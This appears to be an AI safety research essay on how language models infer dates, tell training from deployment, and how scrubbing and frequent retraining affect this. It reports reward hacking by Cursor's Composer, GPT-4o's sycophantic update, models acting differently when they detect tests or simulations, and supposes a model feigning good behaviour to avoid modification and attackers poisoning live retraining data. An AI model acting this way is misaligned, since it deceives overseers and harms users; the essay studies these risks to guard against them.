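A model with no date in its prompt still has a default year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this default in two ways. They asked models for the current year. They also gave models the words "In 2021 there", with various years, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the year the model implicitly treats as the present. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. After post-training, both measures gave a year within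 one year of the end of the post-training data.

By default, then, a model answers as if its training had just ended, so a later date conflicts with its assumption. A well-known example is Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its pretraining data ended in 2024, and when the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it without web access, it refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could go online.

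Web access did not always lead models to accept the current date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026, gives examples from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before answering. After a search about the Department of War, it described news from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". In another case it wrote that the search results might be simulated to test how it handled information from the future. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the doubts mainly wasted effort. One user picked out these few striking cases, so they don't show how often this happened.

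In the Gemini examples, the late date made the model suspect that it was being tested, whereas the usual worry is that a late date will reveal to a model that it is in deployment. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will interpret a date cue correctly, or that all models will respond to it the same way.

### Date resolution

Date resolution is the smallest time difference that a model can detect between two inputs. Detection needs a threshold, such as putting the two inputs in the right order at least 75% of the time. A model with a resolution of one month could usually order two tasks written a month apart, but could not reliably order two written a week apart.

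Models can sometimes identify the month a text describes even when it contains no dates. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, gave OpenAI's gpt-6-luna undated snapshots of the American economy from 147 months, including prices, policy settings and headlines. The model named the exact month in 81% of queries, and it came within one month for 99% of the months. If each guess is off by at most a month, the model will put any two snapshots three months apart in the right order. The only larger errors were for August and September 2026, both off by four months, and Lin and colleagues attribute them to the end of the model's training data.

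Models usually date text much less precisely once it comes from after their training data ends. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave an older model, GPT-4o, undated front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, about nine for each day. For days before October 2023, when its training data ended, it identified the right year 98.5% of the time, the right month 90.4% and the exact day 47.0%. For later days, the figures were 28.8%, 20.7% and 7.9%, and its average error rose from 9.5 days to 414.5. Nearly all the later errors were guesses that were too early, presumably because the model chose dates from the period its training data covered.

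This helps a developer less than it might seem to. A model can treat new tasks differently if it can tell what is newer than its training data, even if it can't tell August from September. A bug report shows how long a model's ability to recognize newer material can last.

Suppose that a library releases a numbered version on the second day of every month, with version 30 in March, when the coding assistant's training data end. On 14 September, a customer reports that since the move to version 36, a function called "stream_rows" has returned rows in the wrong order, and attaches a log with that day's date. The library had added this function in July, in version 34, and it will fix the fault in November, in version 38. The developer then removes one cue after another:

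| Removed from the report | Dates that someone with the full release history could infer | Dates that the assistant could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 September | 14 September |
| The date | From 2 September, probably to 2 October | About September, if releases stayed monthly |
| The date and version number | From 2 July, probably to 2 November | After March, if it knows the library well |
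| The date, version number and function name | Any time since the library first came out | Almost any time |

The latest dates are probable, not certain, because some customers upgrade late. In the third row, the developer widens the range from one day to four months, so the assistant could no longer tell a July report from an October one. But it could still infer that the report is newer than its training data. Only the last step prevents this inference, but it also removes the name the assistant needs to look up the documentation and fix the bug.

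### Anonymised earnings calls and share prices

Most of the measured evidence on scrubbing comes from finance. Researchers there test a model's forecasts on past events, but if the model can identify the company or the date, it may reproduce what happened next from its training data instead of forecasting it. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) addressed this by replacing company names in news headlines. Later methods remove more information. In "entity neutering", one model masks names, numbers, places and dates and rewrites the text around them, and the process repeats until another model can no longer identify the company.

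Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied this method to transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results. They then asked GPT-4o for the company, year and quarter of each call. All the calls took place between 2006 and September 2023, before the end of GPT-4o's training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Calls from | Company | Year | Quarter and year |
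|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100 | 96.0 | 93.2 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| Large companies | 65.8 | 44.7 | 8.1 |
| Small companies | 30.9 | 33.3 | 5.8 |

Guessing at random among 18 years would give about 6%, so scrubbing left a lot of information about dates. The last column probably understates how much. If the model had guessed the quarter at random for each Microsoft call whose year it got right, it would have scored about 15%, not 1.4%. This may be because Apple's fiscal quarters have the same numbers as the calendar quarters in which it reports them, while Microsoft's don't. If the researchers marked answers by calendar quarter, the model could have identified the right call and still been marked wrong.

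Scrubbing worked better on headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues grouped each company's headlines by month and asked GPT-4o for the date. Its average error was about 4 months with the original text and about 55 months with the scrubbed text. It did better on scrubbed headlines from the last 21 months before its cutoff, naming the right year half the time. But its guesses for the whole period were on average 38 months too late, so it may just have tended to guess recent years.

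The most successful attempt to hide date cues used data with hardly any text. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a trading simulation in which models saw only Chinese share prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them. They replaced stock codes with aliases and dates with day numbers, including in everything the models' tools returned. When ten frontier models tried to recover the stocks and dates, none named the right stock on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time. None scored above 1.5% on a combined test, which required the right stock among five guesses and a date within seven trading days of the true one. The combined score is weaker evidence about dates, because a correct date counted only if the model had also found the stock.

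*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) calls the effectiveness of methods for hiding date cues "mixed", and the variation seems to depend largely on how much context is left. A scrubbed headline or a column of prices could come from many different years, while an hour-long call contains dozens of details that fit only one year. Coding agents' work is more like the call, because an agent may read hundreds of files, and any of them could contain a detail that establishes the earliest possible date.

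### Deleting, replacing and training against date cues

Deleting stated dates is easy and removes the cue that needs the least inference. The gpt-6-luna results show that deletion alone leaves every other cue in place.

Replacing dates at random avoids conspicuous gaps but can create contradictions, such as a bug report dated 2019 about a library from 2026. Shifting all the dates in a document by the same amount keeps the intervals between them right, but the version numbers still won't match the new dates. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, ran into a similar problem with a simulation set in August 2026. According to *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, OpenAI's interface had separately given gpt-5-mini the true date, in September 2025, and the model pointed out the conflict and proposed to ask whether it should simulate the later date. In the replies to that post, someone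 asks why the company doesn't use the current date, and the answer is that it couldn't then repeat the same test on later models.

A false date can also change the answer. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models the same economic statistics with real and false dates, and for many dates the forecasts differed greatly. With statistics from May 2021, every model predicted higher growth under the real date than under the false one. A false date may change only part of a model's behaviour. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different current year in the prompt, models reported that year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7%.

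Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events is no more reliable. In one test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o in the system prompt to use no information from after 2010. For the later quarters it answered for, the model was still right 98% of the time about whether growth had exceeded 2.5%. When the user's message repeated the restriction, it declined to answer for most of those quarters, but declining doesn't show that it could no longer access the knowledge.

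Developers can instead leave date cues in place and train the model not to react to them, by presenting the same task under many stated dates. If a quarter of the copies carry dates after the end of the training data, a policy that refuses tasks with those dates would lose a quarter of its reward, so training would push against it. This method takes little work and works even for future years, but developers can use it only for tasks whose right answer is the same in every year. Also, because the stated dates are often false, the model may learn to disregard them and infer the date from the content instead, where the remaining cues are harder to remove.

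A more direct method is to penalise internal features that predict the date. The developer trains a probe to read the date from the model's activations, and trains the model to minimise

L = L_task − λ · L_date

where L_task is the loss on the task, L_date is the probe's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model then gains by making the date harder for the probe to read. The danger is that the information survives in a form which that probe can't read, so the developer would have to keep training new probes to check.

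The results from van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that this danger is real. In one model, they found a single direction in the activations that controlled whether a year called for the past tense, but they found no consistent mechanism behind the year the model gave when asked. Editing the weights to change the year implied by verb tense barely changed the stated year, so a penalty on one feature could easily miss the other. On the other hand, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that their recency signal survived mixed training because nothing in that training discouraged it, as a penalty would. Neither study tested such a penalty.

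### What scrubbing costs

Many tasks require the true date, such as working out when a lease expires, which tax rules apply or whether a security certificate is still valid. An assistant that can't see the date will probably assume one near the end of its training data. The developer could provide a tool that returns the date when a task requires it, but each use of the tool would show the assistant the date that the developer was trying to hide.

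Scrubbing can also remove information unrelated to the date. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict from earnings calls whether a company's credit rating would fall within a year. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Its predictions were better from the original transcripts than from scrubbed ones, and the scrubbed predictions added no statistically significant information to the original ones. The researchers give the example of an announcement of 10,000 layoffs, which may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but scrubbing makes the two announcements identical.

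Wu and colleagues found that restoring either the numbers and dates or the names of companies and people recovered more of the accuracy lost to scrubbing than restoring places did. Their results don't isolate the effect of removing dates, because they grouped dates with other numbers. They attribute about 59% of the loss to the model reading the same passage differently, and the rest to its relying on different passages. But for headlines from the period covered by the model's training data, Glasserman and Lin got better forecasts from anonymised versions than from the originals, apparently because general knowledge about a company had been distracting the model.

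For distribution shift, the most awkward problem with scrubbing is that it can create a new difference between training and deployment. If the developer scrubs training prompts but not live ones, a model can tell them apart by whether the prompt contains a date, without working out whether that date falls after its training ended. Placeholders such as "FIRM_1" would mark training tasks just as clearly.

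The developer could scrub live prompts in the same way, but customers would then face the drawbacks. The developer would also have to scrub everything an agent reads while it works, including search results, new files and the computer's clock. Zhu and colleagues managed this in a closed simulation with six tools by translating each request and each result. An agent that can run any command on a customer's computer has far more ways to come across the date.

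A developer can check for leftover differences by training a classifier to tell scrubbed training prompts from scrubbed live ones of the same type. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the model can probably tell them apart too. Accuracy no better than chance is encouraging but not conclusive, because a large model may pick up cues that the classifier misses.

Given these drawbacks, it makes sense to start by varying the stated date on tasks that don't depend on it and removing timestamps that serve no purpose, since both are easy to do. The longer the training lag (the time between a task arising and a model trained on it entering use), the more a developer has to do beyond this. If the lag is two weeks, few tasks will involve anything absent from the training data, and blurring dates by a month may be enough. If it is six months, the names of new functions alone can reveal that a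 task is newer than the training data.

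## Frequent retraining: how often, on what data, and at what risk

Frequent retraining shortens the training lag, which leaves fewer date cues for a model to react to. But every update costs money and can break something that used to work.

### One retraining cycle

In each retraining cycle, the developer collects recent deployment tasks with the model's responses, scores the responses, updates the model, tests the new version and releases it. The next cycle begins with the tasks that the new version handles. In *How can we solve diffuse threats like research sabotage with AI control?* (April 2025), Hebbar proposed using this kind of frequent retraining for alignment. *Whack-a-mole* suggests updating models every few hours or days instead of every few weeks or months.

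Even within one cycle, the training lag differs from task to task. Suppose the company stops collecting data for each update on Sunday night, takes two days to score and train and two more to test, and releases the new version on Thursday night. A task from Sunday evening has a lag of four days, and one from the previous Monday morning has a lag of almost eleven. If T is the interval between updates and L is the delay between the end of collection and release, the lag ranges from L to L + T and averages L + T/2, which here is 7.5 days. Daily updates would cut the average to 4.5 days, but getting it below four would require faster training or testing.

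### How often to retrain

Let C be the cost of one update, including computing, grading and tests. Suppose the loss from using an outdated model starts at zero and grows by a per day. After t days the developer is losing at per day, so over T days the losses add up to aT²/2. Adding C and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

C/T + aT/2

Frequent updates make the first term large, and infrequent ones make the second term large. The slope, −C/T² + a/2, is zero when

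T = √(2C/a)

If C is 50 and a is 1, the best interval is 10 days and the average cost is 10 per day. An interval of 5 or 20 days would raise the cost to only 12.5, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate. Updating daily makes sense only if C falls to 0.5 or a rises to 100. Since a is the total loss across all users, a product with 100 times as many users can justify updating ten times as often.

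If the newest training data is L days old when the model is released, the average daily cost rises by aL. In this example, a four-day delay adds 4 to the average daily cost. The best retraining interval is still 10 days, and changing it can't remove the extra cost.

A long delay can also cause the developer to miss updates. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated systems that could run only one retraining at a time. If updates are due every 500 steps but each takes 520, every second update is skipped because the previous one is still running, so the developer gets half as many as planned.

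The formula assumes that losses grow steadily, but retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than waiting for a sign of trouble even when the world changes suddenly. Dasari compared a fixed schedule with two triggers for retraining: a limit on the recent error rate and a statistical test for changes in it. With models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the fixed schedule did better after both sudden and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points on artificial data. The error limit used up most of its retrainings on random noise before anything had changed, and the statistical test missed gradual changes. The triggers did better only when the data kept switching back and forth between two states.

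These were small linear models that received the correct answer right after each prediction, which deployed language models rarely do. When the models also learned from every example as it arrived, the schedule made almost no difference.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *a*. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) calls finding the best retraining frequency a major challenge. Changes that don't affect what users ask for shouldn't count towards *a*. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), a method that took this into account retrained far less often when the mix of queries stayed the same.

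A model's own past scores are also the wrong baseline for deciding whether to retrain it. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2022), Agarwal and Nenkova separated the decline of an old model from the gain available by training on newer data. The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on labelled examples from a single period.

| Task | Oldest model, next period | Oldest model, last period | Newest model, last period |
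|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Judging product reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Sorting news articles by section | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

On the first two tasks, the old model's score rose over time, so a developer tracking only that score would have seen no reason to retrain, even though training on newer data would have added 2.2 and 5.0 points.

These gains came from data that was years newer. For news articles, 8.4 points over 12 years is about 0.02 points per ten days, far too little to justify daily updates. The case for retraining every few hours or days therefore depends on tasks that change much faster, such as those involving new software, or on the risk of active failures. If a model behaves badly whenever a task looks newer than its training data, the loss can jump as soon as the lag exceeds the smallest time difference the model can detect,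 and the formula, which assumes steady growth, no longer applies.

### How much old data to keep

For each update, the developer also has to decide how far back the training data should go. A short window leaves few examples to learn from, while a long one includes outdated examples. If s is the noise in a single example and D is how far the correct behaviour drifts from one example to the next, the error from training on the latest n examples is roughly

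s/√n + Dn/2

The second term has n/2 because that is the average age of the examples. The error is smallest when

n = (s/D)^(2/3)

If s is 1 and D is 0.001, the best window is 100 examples and the error is 0.15. With 10 examples it would be 0.32, and with 1,000 it would be 0.53.

Because D is the drift per example, the best window depends on how often requests arrive. If a task becomes eight times as common while the world changes at the same speed, D falls to an eighth of its previous value. The best window then holds four times as many examples but spans half as many days. If requests for leases are a thousandth as common as requests for Python and change at the same speed, the best window for leases covers ten times as many days. Using a single cutoff date for all training data would therefore keep Python examples that are too old or discard lease examples that are still useful.

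A developer rarely knows D. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window without it. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and doubles the window until the results from the longer and shorter windows differ by more than sampling noise could explain. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of the best that a standard error bound allows. They demonstrate the method on binary classification and linear regression, which are much simpler than training a language model.

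Old data does the most harm when correct answers have changed. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, tested this by adding progressively older data to a simulated training set. When only the inputs had shifted (covariate shift), performance stayed flat. When the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed (concept shift), performance held steady at first, then kept falling as more old data was added.

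They then used records of 1.3 million students at 23 American community colleges to predict who would return for a second year. Adding older records improved the predictions at some colleges, made little difference at others, and at still others helped at first but then did harm. Across all the colleges, concept shift had no statistically significant effect, but it had a clear negative effect in the third of cases with the largest training sets. Random variation may have hidden the effect in the smaller sets.

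For the coding assistant, this suggests removing only the old examples whose answers are now wrong, such as calls to functions that have since changed.

A model can also learn how much weight to give old examples. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift*, trained a helper model to weight each example by its content and age, to improve the main model's accuracy on later data. On a collection of 39 million photographs spanning ten years, this raised accuracy by up to a relative 15%. In a test with pictures of cameras and computers, the helper gave more weight to modern-looking devices. The main model became less accurate on the distant past. That matters little if old cameras seldom appear in new photographs, but an assistant that maintains old codebases would need to give older examples more weight.

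### Live updates in coding tools

Some of the fastest published retraining cycles come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It also describes a simplified version of the model's reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model should show nothing when p is below 25%. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to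 dismiss.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits whole codebases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant regressions. When Cursor compared versions on live users, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

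In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a code-completion model using programmers' own corrections instead of a reward. They recorded the programmer's final version of each passage and trained the model to produce it directly. Users accepted 35.7% of the model's suggestions, up from 25.7%. The model also improved for users outside the company, whose code it had not trained on.

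These results show that training on live data can improve a product, but not how much of the improvement comes from the data being recent. Some may come from information about what users want, which simulated tasks capture poorly. To separate the two effects, a company could train one copy of a model on last week's sessions and another on the same number of sessions from six months earlier, then test both on this week's tasks.

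Cursor's short cycle reflects its training method more than how fast programming changes. The method is accurate only for actions taken by the version being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version to get suitable data for the next step.

Training on live data can reduce lateral shift. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell simulated environments from real ones and behaves differently in the simulated ones. Training on real sessions removes that difference.

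Other researchers are trying to do live training without a purpose-built reward. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts lessons from textual feedback, such as error messages, and trains them into the model, which is then redeployed to collect more feedback. *CLaaS* (2026) stores an agent's live sessions and loads each update into the running server. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), models improved after each of two rounds of training on feedback, but the users in the second round were simulated.

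### Losing earlier safety training

A model that trains on new data can lose what it learned from old data, including things the developer wants to keep. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Jain and Shenoy measured it by training one photo classifier on all the data in random order and another on the data one month at a time, in order. By the end of training, the second was far less accurate, although both had seen the same amount of data. But its accuracy then declined more slowly on later photographs, because forgetting had made it rely less on old ones.

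Refusals are at particular risk because few requests in live data call for them. If one coding request in 10,000 is harmful, a window of 100,000 requests contains about ten examples. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that nothing prevents updates meant to add skills from changing the weights behind safe behaviour.

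It also describes a hypothetical case in which live rewards weaken refusals. Suppose users often object to refusals by saying they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. A model trained to satisfy users would learn to give in when someone objects, even if that person is lying.

Developers can include safety examples in the training data for every update, so that the model keeps training on refusals even if customers' requests rarely call for them. This takes little extra work because the examples already exist. However, the examples would gradually become dated, and the model could then learn to refuse only requests that look old.

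### Data shaped by the model's own behaviour

In frequent retraining, each version of the model helps produce the data for the next. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were never penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

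The same thing can happen without any fault in the pipeline. When Tab shows no suggestion, nobody finds out whether the user would have accepted one. If the model wrongly rates its suggestions for a new library as poor, it will seldom show any, and retraining will have little data to correct the error. The developer can counter this by occasionally showing suggestions that the model would have withheld.

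Customers' choices have a similar effect on task coverage. If the assistant drafts poor leases, law firms will stop asking for them, and leases will disappear from the recent data. Each update will then cover a narrower range of tasks, while the average user rating rises because the dissatisfied customers have left. To prevent this, the developer has to keep some training data for tasks that customers have stopped requesting.

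Corrections also depend partly on the model. Dong and colleagues treat the code that remains in the editor as correct, whether the programmer rewrote the suggestion or accepted it. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with a subtle security hole, the hole becomes part of the training target. The researchers filter the data with another model, but it may miss the same holes.

### Manipulated inputs

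Spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters. Frequent retraining could also let them influence the filter. A spammer with many email accounts could mark their own messages as legitimate, and a filter retrained on those reports would start letting the messages through.

The coding assistant could face the same problem. An attacker could publish a software package with a hidden back door, open thousands of accounts and accept every suggestion that uses the package. If the attacker can produce 1,000 sessions before the next update, those sessions make up 0.1% of a window of a million sessions but 10% of a window of 10,000. A short window keeps a model current but gives each attacker more influence.

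Limiting how much data any one account can contribute would help. Excluding new accounts for a few weeks would also help, but it would delay learning from genuine new users. Jackson and colleagues mention no attack of this kind in their descriptions of Tab and Composer, so there is little public evidence about how well such defences work in live retraining.

### When users reward the wrong behaviour

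On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also included fresher data and better use of a user's past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that the new reward, combined with the other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

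OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

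GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, which is not especially frequent. The case is still relevant because it shows what can go wrong with a reward from live users, which faster retraining cycles also depend on.

In a less serious case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to avoid being penalised for risky code by asking the user a question instead. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking them. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

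Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because users trying to get work done will notice it, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for broken code but much less convincing for flattery, which users may enjoy, or for a bad clause in a lease, which they may not discover for years. *Position* (2026) argues that relying on people to decide when and how to update a deployed agent wastes useful feedback. After GPT-4o's sycophantic update, the stronger case is for collecting feedback automatically but letting people decide whether to release the updated agent.

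The reward model that grades responses may need updates too, since the responses change with every version of the model being trained. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes retraining a reward model at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred steps, on a stronger model's assessments of the latest responses. This keeps the reward model trained on responses like those it has to score, but it would not have helped OpenAI unless the stronger model penalised flattery.

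### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test covers only the version tested. An update changes the weights, so the next version may respond differently to the same prompts, and a change meant to improve coding could affect refusals. Google's *Production ML systems* notes that developers who train a model once have ample time to check it before release. But retraining every five hours could produce about 1,750 versions a year, far too many for experts to spend weeks testing each one.

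Small changes are easy to miss. Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points with every update. On a test of 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so no single comparison with the previous version would reveal the decline. After 50 updates, which take just over ten days at one every five hours, the refusal rate would be 90%. The developer could detect the decline by comparing each candidate with the last fully tested version instead of the one just before it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar rule, under which a model that drifts too far from its tested state automatically triggers retesting.

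A developer can run a short set of tests on every candidate version and a full set every week or two. The short set should cover the behaviour that live training is most likely to damage, such as refusals and honesty about failed tasks. The developer needs to replace some of its questions regularly, because a fixed test becomes less informative when it is used repeatedly to choose which versions to keep. The developer also has to keep test prompts out of the live data, or the model may train on them.

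Each day of testing adds to the training lag, because the data is a day older on release. The developer can start training the next version while still testing the last, which avoids missing updates but does not shorten the delay for any one version. If the tests then reveal a fault, both versions may have it.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version before everyone else. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Lecture 6* describes a typical order: tests on stored data, formal approval, a trial with live users and then full release. The live trial can reveal faults that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 50,000 and the service handles 100 million conversations a day, releasing the model to 1% of users would produce about 20 cases on the first day.

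Somebody still has to recognise those cases as faults. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update with a small group before releasing it, but mostly measured whether people liked the model. The company has since added tests for sycophancy, said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when test results are good, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users can give direct feedback. Volunteers may not resemble other users, but they can describe problems that don't show up in ratings.

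The developer also needs a quick way to restore an earlier version's weights. With frequent retraining, the developer then has to remove or rescore the conversations with the faulty version that remain in the recent data, or the next update may bring the fault back.

Monitoring a model's internals could eventually make these checks faster. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking after each update whether the internal features that produce refusals are still there, but says methods for tracking such features through training are not yet mature.

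### Looking up information instead

A search tool can supply current facts without retraining, and mistakes in its sources are easier to correct. If a page in the company's own collection is wrong, the company can delete it, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single piece of information from a model's weights. The weights also stay the same, so earlier tests of the model remain more informative, although they can't cover everything it might read later.

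Looking things up does much less to change behaviour. An assistant that hides failed tests or flatters its users can read the latest documentation and still do both. Documents can include instructions on how to behave, but the model may follow them inconsistently. If the assistant does sloppy work on tasks that look recent, new documents could make the problem worse by adding date cues that make more tasks look recent.

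Retraining is also better for skills that a model can't easily learn from a document, such as knowing when a programmer wants a suggestion or recognising a new style of telephone in a picture. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* found that even image classifiers built on a strongly pre-trained model lost accuracy on pictures from other periods, and recommends regular updates.

Using both methods can let a developer retrain less often. In the earlier example, if looking up new documentation removes three quarters of the loss from an outdated model, a falls from 1 to 0.25 and the best retraining interval doubles from 10 days to 20. But any bad behaviour that only retraining can fix would then last up to ten days longer.

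## When training changes which tasks a model treats as familiar

Retraining on recent tasks can improve a model's work on those tasks without improving its work on the next ones. Suppose the coding assistant is careful with tasks that resemble its training and sloppy with everything else. After the company adds August's Python tasks to the training data, the assistant starts to handle them carefully. It may have become careful in general, or it may now treat August's tasks as familiar while remaining sloppy with anything that still looks new. Both changes earn the same reward, so the company can't tell which one happened until September's tasks arrive.

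Suppose a model works carefully on tasks it treats as familiar and sloppily on all others. Training it on a new kind of task could teach it to work carefully on unfamiliar tasks too, which is what the developer wants. But training could also just add the new tasks to those the model treats as familiar, and the developer would then have to correct the same failure every time the work changed. Barzdukas and colleagues compare these repeated corrections to whack-a-mole.

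A model might behave well in training to avoid being modified, then pursue other goals in deployment. But a model could also learn to behave differently in different settings without any such plan. One training suite may reward any program that passes the tests, while another penalises tampering with them. A model that recognises which suite a task comes from can earn more reward than one that behaves the same way in both, so ordinary training rewards that recognition.

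### Knowledge of training and memory of training

A model could infer what training contains from two sources. The first is general knowledge from pretraining text, which includes research papers, benchmark descriptions and discussions of how AI companies train their models. From these, a model could infer that a self-contained coding problem with unit tests is a likely training task, and that a rambling request about a real company's billing system is not.

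The second source is memory of the training tasks. Post-training may leave traces of particular prompts, formats and phrasings, so that the model treats a task without them as unfamiliar. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a recency signal in model activations, which is evidence that training leaves some traces of this kind.

A model could learn to recognize its training tasks from its pretraining text or from memory of post-training, and either alone could be enough. If the pretraining text accidentally included a company's training environments, the model would not need to remember them from post-training. If the text ended in 2018, the model would know nothing about current training methods and could rely only on memory. In practice the two sources probably combine, with the model forming a rough guess in pretraining and refining it in post-training. A developer can filter descriptions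 of its environments out of the pretraining text, but it can't stop a model from encountering its own training tasks.

There is some evidence that models can apply what they have read about training. In an experiment listed alongside posts by the research group Geodesic, researchers gave models invented documents about several graders, then trained them in environments that used only some of those graders. The models also learned to optimise for graders they had read about but never trained with.

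### A model as a weighted mix of policies

Barzdukas and colleagues study a simplified version of the problem, in which training can't change any policy and can only change how often the model follows each one. The model is a mixture

π(y|x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x)

where each πᵢ is a fixed policy and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. To keep them that way during training, each weight depends on an unrestricted number ηᵢ, called a logit, through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ).

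If rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks, the whole model earns R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Reinforcement learning moves each logit in the direction that increases R, at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy therefore gains if it earns more than the current average and loses if it earns less. The factor wᵢ appears because the model rarely follows a policy with a small weight, so that policy's results have little effect on the update.

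Barzdukas and colleagues prove two consequences. The first, concentration, is that the weight of every policy that earns less than the best reward shrinks to zero. The second, amplification, is that when two policies both earn the best reward but start with different weights, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing.

The proof of amplification uses the quantity vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), which is large when a policy's weight is small. For two equally rewarded policies, v changes at the same rate, so the difference between their values stays at a constant c. The ratio of the larger weight to the smaller is 1 + c/v, where v is the value for the policy with the larger weight. This v falls during training, so the ratio rises.

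The researchers leave open how the weight finally divides among policies tied for the highest reward, but the answer follows from their update rule. The changes in the logits always add up to zero, so the product of all the v's is constant. Since v grows without limit for the policies with lower rewards, it has to fall to zero for at least one of the tied policies. The differences between the tied policies' v's are fixed, so only the smallest v can reach zero. All the weight therefore ends up on the tied policy that started with the most.

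Whether training amplifies a difference between equally rewarded policies depends on the form of the update. Under natural gradient ascent, the weights follow the replicator equation, so the ratio between those policies never changes. Practical training matches neither case exactly, because it estimates the gradient from a limited sample of responses. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect in that setting, where a behaviour the model happens to explore early can become locked in over an equally rewarded one.

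If policies can improve with practice, as they do in *Physics of RL*, a head start matters less than it would if they were fixed, because a policy that starts behind can catch up.

### Two labels on identical questions

To build a real model that behaved like such a mixture, Barzdukas and colleagues started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model, and multiple-choice questions labeled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They wrote example answers for two policies. "Alice" answers correctly under A and refuses under B, and "Bob" does the reverse. Every answer begins with the policy's name, so it is clear which policy the model is following.

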